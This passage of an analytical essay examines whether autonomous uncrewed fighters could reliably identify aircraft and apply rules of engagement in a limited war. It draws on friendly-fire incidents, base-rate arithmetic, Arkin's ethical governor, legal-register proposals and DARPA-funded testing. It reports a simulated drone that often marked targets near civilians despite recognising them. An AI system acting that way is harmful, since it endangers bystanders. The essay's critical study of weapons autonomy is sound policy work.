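A drafter can reduce the number of innocent aircraft marked as hostile by requiring two tests that fail for different reasons to agree. Suppose each test wrongly marks 5 per cent of innocent aircraft as hostile and correctly marks 90 per cent of hostile ones. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly mark only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of innocent aircraft, or one in 400. But both will correctly mark only 81 per cent of hostile aircraft, so nearly one in five will escape, compared with one in ten under a single test.

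The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. An electrical fault can disable both an aircraft's transponder and its radio, so the lack of a coded reply and the lack of an answer to a radio call may result from a single failure. A controller who mislabels a track passes the mistake to every fighter on the network, and a pilot may then mistake the repeated error for independent confirmation. A careful rule therefore requires at least one positive sign that an aircraft is hostile, even when two signs that it is friendly are missing.

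An uncrewed jet may carry a radar and a camera, but if one program trained on one set of data interprets both, it may misidentify an aircraft from the two sensors at the same time.

### From Vietnam to the Gulf War

American fighters entered the Vietnam War with the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that could in theory hit an aircraft the crew couldn't see. At some times and places, the rules of engagement required crews to identify the target by eye before firing. Many would have done so anyway, because a few MiGs might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft on a given day. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment of the 1960s also broke down so often that an aircraft that didn't answer an IFF signal was probably American. To identify a target by eye, crews had to fly into a close fight, which suited the more agile MiGs. Stillion counts only two confirmed kills beyond visual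 range in the whole war.

The Sparrow also performed badly for other reasons. In the two main bombing campaigns, American crews fired 612 Sparrows and hit with 56, or about 9 per cent, although pre-war tests had suggested 71 per cent. Its designers had expected it to be used against bombers flying high and straight, and its vacuum tubes were unreliable. Nobody can say how many MiGs escaped because of the visual rule alone.

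By 1991 the United States could allow a looser rule. In the Gulf War, coalition pilots could attack any aircraft that the crew of an E-3 radar aircraft had declared hostile. Without that declaration they needed two independent sources of identification, and only the F-15C had the equipment to provide both itself. Coalition aircrew shot down 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft, 16 of them beyond visual range. In those long-range engagements, 22 of the 28 Sparrow missiles fired hit the target or its debris. Stillion found no case of coalition fighters hitting their own side.

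These were unusually good conditions. The E-3 crews could watch aircraft take off from about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases, so they knew where most contacts had come from, and they supplied the identification in 27 of the 33 engagements. Civil flights over Iraq had almost stopped. American pilots also fired from an average of about 19 km, a tenth of the range that Pakistani officials claimed for one shot in May 2025. The record shows that crews can identify aircraft reliably beyond visual range when they have a nearly complete picture of the sky, but not that they can do so at 200 km, beside a busy airway, without radar aircraft.

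An enemy can also attack the source of that picture. Iran struck a Saudi air base in March 2026 and hit an E-3 on the ground, according to Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). The US Air Force owned only 16 E-3s when the war began, and six were at that base.

### Mistakes by people who looked

Requiring visual identification doesn't guarantee that it will be correct. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15Cs patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq found two slow contacts at low altitude, which were US Army Black Hawk helicopters. One part of the helicopters' IFF equipment was set to the code for a different area. The lead F-15 pilot received a friendly reply on an encrypted channel, but it lasted only about a second.

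The lead F-15 pilot flew past at high speed and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24s. They were Black Hawks bearing American flags, but the fuel tanks on their stub wings made their outline somewhat like an Mi-24's. His wingman made a separate pass and called "tally two", meaning he had seen two aircraft. The leader took this as a second visual identification, but the wingman later said he hadn't identified them. Controllers aboard an E-3 had tracked the helicopters earlier and did not intervene. The F-15s shot down both, killing all 26 people aboard.

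Thirty years later the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a landing fighter for a missile. On the night of 21–22 December 2024 the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman was recovering its jets in the Red Sea during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. The cruiser fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18F Super Hornets. One missile destroyed its target after the crew ejected, and the other missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

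Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Link 16, the radio network on which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the voyage. The sailors on watch didn't know it was out of order, so they took the lack of a reply as evidence about the jets rather than a fault in their own equipment.

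The investigators still blamed people as well as machines, and concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a crew that failed to challenge the error forcefully enough. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on seven of the 45 days before the incident.

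In the largest recent case, which is also the least understood, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that the shooting was a mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged it. CENTCOM at first referred only to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Press reports summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* then attributed all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and Military Times gave the same account in May.

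Nobody has published the cause of the F-15E losses over Kuwait. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech article drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace and that one had killed six American soldiers. Investigators were checking whether the F-15Es' IFF had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes. The damage to the jets suggested small missiles fired from behind. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to see the jets in daylight and still have misidentified them. In October an updated congressional report still called the losses an "apparent" friendly-fire incident, according to Financial Express' *US Iran war losses*.

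A person decided to fire in all of these cases, which weakens any claim that human judgement makes identification safe. The cases give less support to replacing that person with a machine. A program on the Gettysburg would have received the same degraded data, and whether it fired would have depended on how its designers had programmed it to treat an unknown contact during a missile attack. Software might have done better in 1994, because it would not have mistaken "tally two" for an identification and could have compared the helicopters' position with the track the E-3 had held earlier, if somebody had connected the two systems.

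### The same classifier in two wars

How often an identification is wrong depends on the mix of friendly and enemy aircraft in the air as well as on the quality of the test. On the first day of the 1991 air campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 1,300 combat missions over Iraq, and Iraqi fighters flew about 100. Stillion assumes that IFF worked on 95 per cent of coalition missions and puts the failures that day at about 75, although 5 per cent of 1,300 is 65. With 65 friendly aircraft and 100 Iraqi aircraft not answering IFF, an aircraft that did not answer would have had a 39 per cent chance of being friendly. Four days later the coalition flew about 800 missions and the Iraqis 25, so 40 friendly aircraft would have failed to answer and the chance would have been 62 per cent. It rose because Iraqi missions fell more sharply than coalition missions, with the same assumed rate of IFF failure.

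The share of hostile aircraft in the whole group, which statisticians call the base rate, has just as strong an effect on a very good classifier (a program that sorts tracks into hostile and not hostile). Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 tracks of which 10 are hostile, it flags on average 9.9 hostile aircraft and 9.9 of the other 990, so half the aircraft it marks for attack are not hostile.

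| Hostile aircraft among 1,000 tracks | Hostile aircraft flagged | Innocent aircraft flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |

The bottom row resembles an all-out war in which civil flights have stopped and half of all contacts are enemies. The upper rows resemble a limited war, where airliners keep flying, neighbours send patrols to watch and the enemy puts up a few aircraft at a time. The earlier calculation of when to fire required more than 99 per cent certainty if a wrong shot was 100 times as harmful as losing one's own aircraft. This classifier's warning just about reaches that level in the all-out war, but in the limited war it is right only about half the time.

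The classifier would not have to judge every airliner, because controllers would first remove the flights whose transponder signals match their flight plans. If they remove 900 of the 1,000 tracks, leaving 10 hostile and 90 innocent aircraft, the share of flagged aircraft that are innocent falls from 50 to 8 per cent. This is a good reason to connect armed jets to civil air traffic data.

But the remaining 90 are hard to identify, such as an airliner with a broken transponder, a neutral patrol that won't answer or a diverted cargo flight. If the classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of those, nearly half of the flagged aircraft are again innocent.

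A second test helps more if it is independent of the first. If another classifier with the same error rates checks the aircraft flagged in the limited war, an average of 9.8 hostile aircraft and 0.1 innocent ones remain flagged. The innocent share falls to 1 per cent, which is the mathematical case for the two-source rule.

The arithmetic applies to pilots too, and people are poor at it. The Gettysburg's crew had spent the evening expecting missiles and believed that no friendly jets were left in the air, so they badly underestimated the chance that a contact was American. A program can apply a base rate consistently, but someone has to supply the right one. If engineers train and test it on a set in which half the aircraft are hostile, and don't correct for this, its stated confidence that an aircraft is hostile will be far too high in a sky where only one in a hundred is. The base rate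 can also change within an hour, when an airport reopens or the enemy sends up a large formation.

### Decoys, disguises and unfamiliar conditions

A 99 per cent success rate may be realistic in a laboratory. MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military ground vehicles that the Pentagon gathered in the 1990s, has long been a standard test, and neural networks passed 99 per cent on its usual ten-vehicle version about a decade ago. Researchers usually train the networks on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test them on images taken from 15 degrees, so the view changes little. The ground is also similar in both sets, and nobody was trying to hide the vehicles.

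A larger change can ruin the result. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example in 2021, in remarks that Defense One reported. An experimental program had learned to find a missile on the ground from images taken at a slant. When it was given images from another sensor looking almost straight down, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was still about 90 per cent. This was an official's anecdote about an early program and a ground target, and software has improved a great deal since. Frequent errors made with high confidence would still be dangerous in an armed jet, because a rule such as "fire above 99 per cent" offers no protection when the confidence figure is wrong. The fighter tests described earlier did not measure this risk, because their organisers had settled beforehand which aircraft was the opponent.

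An enemy can use a decoy such as the American MALD, a small expendable aircraft that imitates the radar signature of a much larger one, to draw fire and waste missiles, which is an ordinary military loss. A fighter that flies along an airline route with a false civil identity is more serious for a limited war, because one successful attack gives the other side a reason to distrust real airliners.

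The worst deception would trick the classifier into targeting a neutral aircraft. A losing side might benefit from the outrage if its enemy shot one down, and could try to cause this by flying so close to the neutral aircraft that the two tracks merge. In September 2018 a Syrian missile crew aiming at Israeli jets hit a Russian Il-20 and killed the 15 people aboard. Russia accused the Israeli pilots of using the Il-20 as cover, which Israel denied. The incident damaged relations between Russia and Israel, which shows that a government can suffer politically even when its enemy fired the missile.

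A's order guards against this by requiring the jets to hold fire when an unidentified aircraft comes within 10 km of the target. The rule would protect more people if it covered every bystander, including known airliners, but B's pilots would then know that they are safe within 10 km of an airway. A commander could shorten the distance, which would put passengers at more risk, or accept that some of B's fighters will escape.

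Designers must also decide how the program treats an aircraft that resembles nothing in its training. A simple classifier assigns every aircraft to the closest type it was trained on, so it may label a new business jet as whichever military aircraft it most resembles. Researchers have built classifiers that can return "unknown", which is often the most valuable result in a limited war. But this is only useful if the armed jet then holds fire or requests help, and the Gettysburg's crew fired at aircraft that were labelled "unknown".

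### Sending a machine to look

The best argument for uncrewed aircraft here is that an air force could send one to identify a possible enemy by sight and accept that it may not come back. The visual rule was dangerous in Vietnam because two men had to fly close to the other aircraft to obey it. This argument depends little on how good the uncrewed aircraft's software is.

If B's fighters can shoot from 100 km, a jet that approaches to 19 km at the closing speed of 530 metres a second used earlier spends about two and a half minutes within their range. Few commanders would order a crew to do that just to be more certain about a contact, but they might well order a machine to. Recent practice suggests that the United States tolerates losing uncrewed aircraft. Of the 42 American aircraft that the Congressional Research Service listed as lost or damaged in the 40-day campaign against Iran, 24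 were MQ-9 Reaper drones, Military Times reports. The head of the US Air Force nonetheless praised the Reaper as perhaps the most valuable aircraft of the campaign. By October the list had grown to include 45 Reapers, according to Financial Express.

The distance of 19 km comes from a television camera and telescope that the US Air Force fitted to F-4Es in the 1970s. This equipment could identify a fighter at that range or more, and a large aircraft at 90 to 150 km. So even a camera of that period could have distinguished an airliner from a fighter at long range in clear air, and that alone would prevent some of the worst mistakes. Telling one country's fighters from another's is harder, and may require seeing the markings.

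The Lieber Institute article on uncrewed wingmen draws a legal conclusion from this. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the information they can reasonably obtain. A pilot with a wingman 50 km ahead can obtain more than a pilot alone in a confused fight, so a court could find that an error which once counted as an honest mistake was now a failure to check. On that reasoning, an air force that buys such aircraft takes on a duty to use them to verify targets as well as to attack them.

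An uncrewed jet can also wait longer than a crewed one, as the calculation of when to fire showed, but more time does not necessarily provide more evidence. If a classifier has misidentified an aircraft from the front, ten more readings from the front will probably repeat the error. The jet has to move to a different angle or use a different sensor to get new evidence.

A jet sent to inspect a contact may be too slow to catch it, and can look like an attacker as it approaches. The 1994 pilots passed within a few hundred metres of the Black Hawks and still mistook them for the enemy helicopters they expected to see. A recorded image is easier to check than a glimpse from a cockpit, but software trained only on images of Black Hawks without external tanks might have made the same mistake.

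A closer look at an unidentified aircraft also strengthens the case for human approval at least as much as for delegation, because the jet can send its picture to a person while the link works. If the enemy is jamming the link, the picture is available only to the software.

### What the public knows about error rates

Armed forces publish some of their mistakes but very little about how often they make them. The friendly-fire cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the services knows how many times a crew looked at an ambiguous contact and correctly held fire. Stillion had to assume a 95 per cent success rate for IFF. The libraries of radar signatures are secret, and so is how well fighters' radars match aircraft against them, because an enemy who knew where recognition failed would fly there. The Navy also removed many of the conclusions from its public report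 on the Gettysburg.

No air force appears to have published a measured false-alarm rate for software that picks airborne targets. If a government says its classifier is safe enough for a limited war, its parliament and neighbours would therefore have to take the claim on trust.

How good the software should be is a separate dispute. DeSon (2014), in *Automating the right stuff*, warned that demanding guaranteed legal compliance from a robot pilot could lead to "even higher standards for perfection" in air combat, which human crews would then fail to meet. The warning has some merit as a legal argument, but there is a good practical reason to hold software to a higher standard than pilots, because a flaw in a classifier is present in every jet that carries it, whereas a pilot's misjudgement affects one engagement. The Gettysburg's IFF trouble was partly due to a shared software flaw. According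 to TWZ, a naval officer told reporters that the Navy had found the underlying software problem "across the board" and not just on cruisers.

Proving a very low error rate takes a great deal of testing. If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and no more than 1 per cent of those the classifier marks as hostile may be innocent, it can wrongly mark only about one innocent aircraft in 10,000. To show that at the usual 95 per cent level of statistical confidence, testers would need some 30,000 innocent tracks without a single false alarm. An air force could do this for airliners by running the program aboard unarmed aircraft near busy airways for a few months and counting its errors against flights whose identity is known. It could publish the total without revealing how recognition works. But it can't collect 30,000 tracks of neutral patrols, damaged fighters and airliners fleeing a closed airport,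 which are the aircraft the jets over the island would most need to identify correctly.

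## Whether hostile intent and rules of engagement can be put into software

Suppose A's uncrewed jets have identified a contact correctly, and it is one of B's fighters. Inside the zone around the island they may fire, because A's government has declared B's combat aircraft hostile there. Outside the zone, permission depends on what the fighter is doing and why. Imagine that A draws a line on the map between the zone and B's coast to the north, and issues this rule for the airspace outside the zone:

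> Engage military aircraft that commit a hostile act or show hostile intent, south of the line, unless civil traffic is at risk.

A pilot would understand this wording after one reading, but a programmer has to turn each phrase into something a computer can calculate from sensor data. Some phrases are much harder to convert than others.

### One rule, clause by clause

"South of the line" is a geometric condition, but the rule doesn't specify whose position counts, or when. A fighter flying at 265 metres a second covers nearly 15 km during a missile's 56-second flight. If it was 10 km south of the line and heading home when A fired, it could be about 5 km north of the line when the missile arrived. B's fighter could also stay north of the line and shoot at a patrol south of it. Once the drafter has settled these points, software can apply the boundary reliably.

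"Military aircraft" needs a threshold, because identification gives a probability and somebody has to choose how high it must be.

Applying the phrase "commit a hostile act" is mostly a matter of detection. A missile launch produces heat and a fast new track, and a program can check whether that track leads towards a friendly aircraft. Physical contact is harder to interpret. In March 2023 a Russian Su-27 fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. According to The War Zone's *Russian Su-27's Missile Missed RC-135 Spy Plane After Deliberate Launch*, it is still unclear to what extent the pilot meant to hit the drone. The drone's sensors could record the collision but could not show whether it was an attack or bad flying.

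Judging whether an aircraft shows hostile intent requires a prediction. A program could estimate the chance that a fighter will shoot within the next minute from its range, speed, heading and radar signals. To learn this from examples, it would need data from many past encounters with known outcomes, but real attacks in limited wars are rare. Engineers can simulate thousands more, though the simulated enemy behaves the way they expect a real one to.

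Even a good prediction would not fully establish a pilot's intent, because two pilots can do the same thing for different reasons. B's pilot may be using fire-control radar to test the patrol's intentions, as the Sanremo handbook suggests, rather than to guide a missile.

The condition "unless civil traffic is at risk" combines all of these problems. A program can predict where the missile and the wreckage might go and compare that area with the tracks of airliners. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an airliner, or one in a thousand. DeSon asked a similar question about the law's ban on excessive casualties, which was whether programmers would have to fix a number at which the machine would stop.

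The exception can also defeat its own purpose. If B's fighter is attacking an airliner, civil traffic is at risk, so a program that applied the rule literally would hold fire and let the attack continue. A person would see that the exception exists to protect the passengers. The drafter can fix this by writing "at risk from the engagement", but only if they anticipate the case.

### A fighter that locks on and turns away

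A harder case for this rule is a fighter that behaves like an attacker and then leaves. Suppose one of A's uncrewed jets is patrolling 40 km south of the line. B's fighter crosses the line and flies straight at the jet with its radar locked on, tracking that one target continuously as it would to guide a missile. After 30 seconds, when it is 8 km south of the line, the fighter turns back. A fairly hard turn takes about 22 seconds, and the flight back to the line takes another 30. The fighter has spent 82 seconds south of the line without firing.

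The table shows where a missile averaging 900 metres a second would reach it, ignoring the patrolling jet's own movement.

| When A's jet fires | What B's fighter is doing at that moment | Where the missile reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| As it crosses the line | Closing, locked on | 9 km south of the line, starting its turn |
| 30 seconds later | Closing, locked on, about to turn | 3 km south of the line, flying home |
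| 52 seconds after the crossing | Flying home | 5 km north of the line |

Even a missile fired at the moment of crossing arrives after B's pilot has begun to turn away. The rule has to be based on the pilot's intent at launch, but the pilot may give up before the missile hits.

A fighter's turn away is ambiguous too. Some radar-guided missiles follow the echo of the fighter's radar, so the pilot has to keep the radar pointed at the target until the missile hits. If a fighter carries only these missiles, turning away ends its attack. Newer missiles carry their own radar, and pilots commonly fire one and then turn for home, so the turn may be part of the attack. A program would need data on which missiles the fighter carried and whether it had launched one.

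A programmer could write a rule that treats a lock held for 20 seconds by a closing fighter as hostile intent, and cancels that finding if the fighter turns away without launching. The rule would be reasonable, because force in self-defence is lawful only while the threat lasts. But software following it would fire on B's pilot ten seconds before the turn. With a limit of 35 seconds, it would not fire on B's pilot, but a real attacker would have 15 more seconds.

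The choice between 20 and 35 seconds depends on what A's government wants the line to achieve. If the line is meant to keep fighters away from a tanker and its crew, a short limit makes sense. If A drew it mainly to give B a clear place to turn around, a longer limit makes more sense, because a short one could mean firing on pilots who are about to turn. The software can apply either limit, but it can't determine from radar data which one is right.

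### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put such rules into a weapon is the "ethical governor", which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built as a prototype. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works in five steps:

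1. The weapon's control software proposes an attack.
2. An evidence module turns sensor and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. The governor checks these statements against a list of prohibitions, and a single match blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for a rule that requires the attack. If it finds none, the weapon holds fire even though nothing forbids the shot.
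5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do least unintended harm, and blocks the attack if the harm is too great for the value of the target.

The law of war goes into permanent memory, which can change only with the permission of two people. The rules of engagement for each mission go into temporary memory.

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype on a simulated drone that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one run it found enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected cultural sites. In another it found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi, and chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings. Arkin's team invented the weapon effects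 and the scale of acceptable harm for the test.

These runs are good evidence that a program can enforce explicit prohibitions. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic does not have to be deep because the rules are "so explicit in many cases". That is true of rules about hospitals and boundaries, but not of rules about hostile intent. To apply A's rule, the governor would need the evidence module to supply a statement such as "the target shows hostile intent". That statement could be wrong even if the governor applied the rule perfectly. A stated assumption of the design is that the sensors can classify targets and report how certain they are, and in both runs the enemy had already been identified.

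The fourth step also creates a problem for a government that wants restraint. Rules of engagement usually permit force without requiring it, so a commander can refuse a lawful shot. The governor fires only when a rule requires it to, so A's programmer would have to change "may engage" to "must engage" before the jet could fire. The jet would then take every proposed shot that passed the other checks, unless an operator or another part of the software stopped it.

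Arkin did not learn whether the Pentagon would use his design. He told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

### Rules of engagement as legal clauses

A much newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on who has the authority to fire. It would have governments list every autonomous system in a legal register under a responsible person or organisation, and write its orders in a form that both lawyers and machines can read.

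A planner would draft the mission order in the usual military format and pair paragraphs with coded rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice the system must give. An officer approves the whole plan with a cryptographic signature, which records who set the limits. Before launch, the rules go into a chip on the aircraft. The chip checks each proposed act and can allow it, deny it or refer it to a named commander. Some kinds of attack would need separate approval from several officers. The aircraft's authority ends at the time and place limits, even if its communications link is dead. When the link returns, the aircraft sends back a record of every verdict.

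Referral to a commander helps with the fighter that locks on and turns away, because the drafter no longer has to classify every doubtful case as "fire" or "hold". But B's fighter is south of the line for only 82 seconds, and jamming would stop the request from getting through, so the drafter would still have to decide what the jet does when no answer arrives in time.

The design could also help allies who disagree about self-defence. Each country could record its own restrictions in an agreement between the two countries' systems, and both systems would check them before acting. This could stop one country's jet from assigning the other's jet a task that the receiving jet's government forbids, although the disagreement would remain.

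Blycha and colleagues illustrate a mission plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, which follows four coded rules while out of contact. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The example deals with manoeuvres within set limits, so it gives no evidence that anyone can write a workable clause for hostile intent. They say that their system would apply the commander's judgement to each engagement before the machine acts, but the machine would apply what the commander wrote before take-off, and the commander may not have imagined a fighter that turns back.

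Writing such orders is a skill. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which a commander sets out beforehand how an autonomous system should behave. It argues that commanders would have to be good at reasoning through complex hypothetical cases. They would practise in simulation, with time to study the consequences of their decisions. A commander trained this way would probably have caught the exception that protects an attacker near an airliner. But training can't guarantee that a commander will think of everything an enemy might do, and the enemy has a reason to look for what the commander missed.

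### Measuring whether a machine follows the rules

Whichever design an air force chooses, it has to find out whether the weapon behaves acceptably. DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it, including whether the weapon follows the commander's intent (DARPA, 2024). The programme does not build weapons or write their software. DARPA gave contracts to seven organisations. One of them, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024).

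The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, was frank about the odds: "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. DARPA funded the work, and several of the researchers come from Kitware, one of the seven contractors. They broke down five broad principles, such as reliability and human responsibility, into 135 things a simulator can record. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for the simulator, which can produce thousands of variations. Each run receives a difficulty score from 0 to 100 and a pass or fail on each item.

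Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone in 215 set-ups, where it searched for military equipment. The drone was good at recognising objects, including bystanders, and usually completed its mission. But it often failed to hold back from marking targets near civilians, even in easy conditions. The researchers concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The drone would have passed a test that measured only mission success. The results show that recognising a civilian and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and a jet over the island would need both.

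Each result has a difficulty score and a confidence figure, which is the share of items passed. In the paper's worked example, the system passes every item in one run and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest item, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to 66 per cent. An official who looked only at the score would mistake the failure for an improvement.

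A more serious limitation for air combat is that *REBAR* bases difficulty on physical conditions, so a case is easy on a clear day in an open field and hard in rain and clutter. The fighter that locks on and turns away would be a hard case even in perfect weather, because it is difficult to tell what the pilot means to do. Testers could add such cases, but they would first have to agree on the right response to each. Diller and colleagues also note that simulation cannot measure how well the physical system would withstand an enemy's tampering, or whether its off switch would work.

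Measurement becomes even harder when two values conflict. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that good measures of ethical qualities already exist, and ask how a computer should weigh those qualities against each other. They work at the University of New South Wales, another of the seven contractors, and also had US defence funding.

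Their example is an autonomous weapon in two invented scenarios. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of attacking, and "proportionality" for how far ethical considerations allow it. The first scenario averages 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. Three ways of setting the weights give these results:

| Basis for the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
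|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of each measure's results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison of the spreads with each other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Difference between the results and an expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

A higher total means a better case for using the weapon. Two methods favour using it in the first scenario, while the method that includes an expert's view favours the second. Akay and colleagues reasonably conclude that human judgement matters, but their method includes it in an odd way. Proportionality receives 93 per cent of the weight because the expert's forecast of how its results would vary was less accurate, although the expert never said it was more important.

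Akay and colleagues argue that casualties should count for less if they were high in every scenario, because they would not help to distinguish the options. That may be sensible for choosing which simulations to run next. But the researchers suggest that a weapon could use the same approach to decide whether to fire, which could lead it to discount the harm that a commander most wants to avoid.

### Whether a machine can hold fire longer

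Arkin argues for armed robots partly on the grounds that they could show more restraint than soldiers. Routledge, the publisher of his 2009 book, says it shows that the first steps towards robots that behave more ethically than soldiers are within reach. One reason he gives is that a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for better evidence when a frightened soldier would shoot.

Having uncrewed jets wait for the enemy to fire first could help a great deal in a limited war. Suppose B's fighters lock on to A's uncrewed patrols 20 times in a month and intend to fire only once. If A's jets fire at every lock, they attack 19 aircraft that were not about to fire. If they wait for a launch, A might lose one jet but no crew.

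The benefit depends on A's government being willing to lose the jet. Arkin concedes that there is no guarantee a robot will put civilians' lives ahead of its own survival, and argues that designers must build it to do so. An air force with few jets, or with secret equipment aboard them, would have a strong reason to make them defend themselves early.

An enemy can also exploit restraint. If B learns that A's jets never fire first, B's pilots can choose when to attack and always get the first shot. If each shot has an even chance of hitting, A would lose about five jets in ten such attacks. A could set its jets to fire sooner, but that would give up the restraint that made them attractive.

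No published test has measured how long an armed machine will wait under threat, or how often waiting leads to a better decision. The ethical governor's two runs did not test this because nobody was threatening the drone. Arkin gives a sound reason why such restraint is possible, but whether a jet waits depends on the threshold its owner chooses.

### Shooting in the machine's own defence

When B's fighter locks on to an uncrewed jet, the jet may be the only thing in danger. A hostile act can include an attack on protected property, so a government could treat an attack on its uncrewed jet as grounds for shooting back. But force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and killing a pilot is harder to justify when there is no crew to save.

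The jet can usually turn away, jam the enemy's radar or release decoys first, none of which needs authority to kill. A's commander might allow the jet to shoot down incoming missiles and uncrewed attackers, but let it fire at a crewed fighter in self-defence only after that fighter has launched a weapon. When the jet is escorting a crewed tanker, the commander could let it act on hostile intent, because waiting would endanger the tanker's crew.

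Such a rule requires the jet to identify whom the enemy is threatening. If the jet is flying beside the tanker and B's fighter has both in its radar beam, it may be impossible to tell which one the pilot is targeting. The drafter could program the jet to treat people as the target whenever any are nearby. The jet would then fire sooner near a tanker than it would alone, and B's pilots might not know this until it fired.

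If the Russian fighter had hit an armed jet instead of the MQ-9, a rule that treated any damaging contact as a hostile act would have allowed the jet to shoot it down after what may have been an accident. An air force could exclude collisions from the rule, but then an enemy could ram its jets with little fear of being shot. Requiring a person to approve any response to a collision would be safer, since the damage is already done and a few minutes' delay would do little harm.

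### When the enemy knows the threshold

An adversary can learn A's rules by watching how A's jets react. Suppose each jet locks its radar on to any fighter that comes within a certain distance, and B knows only that the distance is between 20 and 100 km. B could find the threshold to within one kilometre in seven flights by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. If the jets fire without warning, B could use uncrewed aircraft for the tests. B might also learn every threshold at once from a jet that crashed in its territory, much as transponders from downed MiGs helped Israel and the United States in the 1960s and 1970s.

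Once B knows the threshold, its pilots can fly just outside it all day, or come in with their radars off and lock on at the last moment. B could also provoke a shot by sending an old jet across the line with its radar locked on, then publish pictures of the wreckage. A's aircraft would have fired as programmed, but A's government would still have to explain why it fired.

An enemy can learn human pilots' habits too, but pilots differ from one another and may notice that someone is testing them. Software could count repeated approaches and raise an alarm if its designers had thought to include this. A could also vary the threshold at random, so that B would need many more flights to estimate it. But A's jets would then sometimes fire on one pilot and spare another who had done the same thing, which would be hard to defend to a court or to a neighbour who had lost an aircraft.

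Secrecy is not always an advantage, because B can respect a boundary only if it knows where it is, as Schelling argued about limits in war. A might therefore announce the line but keep secret its criteria for judging an approach. This works best if the announced line keeps B's pilots far enough away that they rarely come close to meeting the secret criteria.

### The missile fired at a British aircraft in 2022

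Difficulties with software are an argument for human decisions only if people interpret orders better, which they do not always do. On 29 September 2022, two Russian Su-27s were following an unarmed British RC-135 surveillance aircraft in international airspace over the Black Sea when one of them fired a missile. Ben Wallace, then Britain's defence secretary, told Parliament that the fighter had released it "in the vicinity" of the British aircraft (Jennings, 2022). Russia called it a technical malfunction, and Wallace said that British analysis supported this explanation.

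The BBC gave a different account a year later, based on three senior Western defence sources. A Russian ground controller had told the pilot something like "you have the target", which the pilot took as permission to fire. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that the first missile failed to lock on to the aircraft. The BBC described this as a miss, not a malfunction. The second Su-27 pilot, who did not think they had permission, swore at the first over the radio. The first pilot then released another missile, which fell from the wing and did not fly towards the target.

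Parts of this remain uncertain, and nobody has published the recordings. American documents leaked in April 2023 also said that the pilot had misunderstood an order, but they said the missile had malfunctioned. Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the Royal Air Force, suggested to The War Zone that the pilot might have realised his mistake, broken the radar lock to save the aircraft and dropped the second missile to make a malfunction look plausible.

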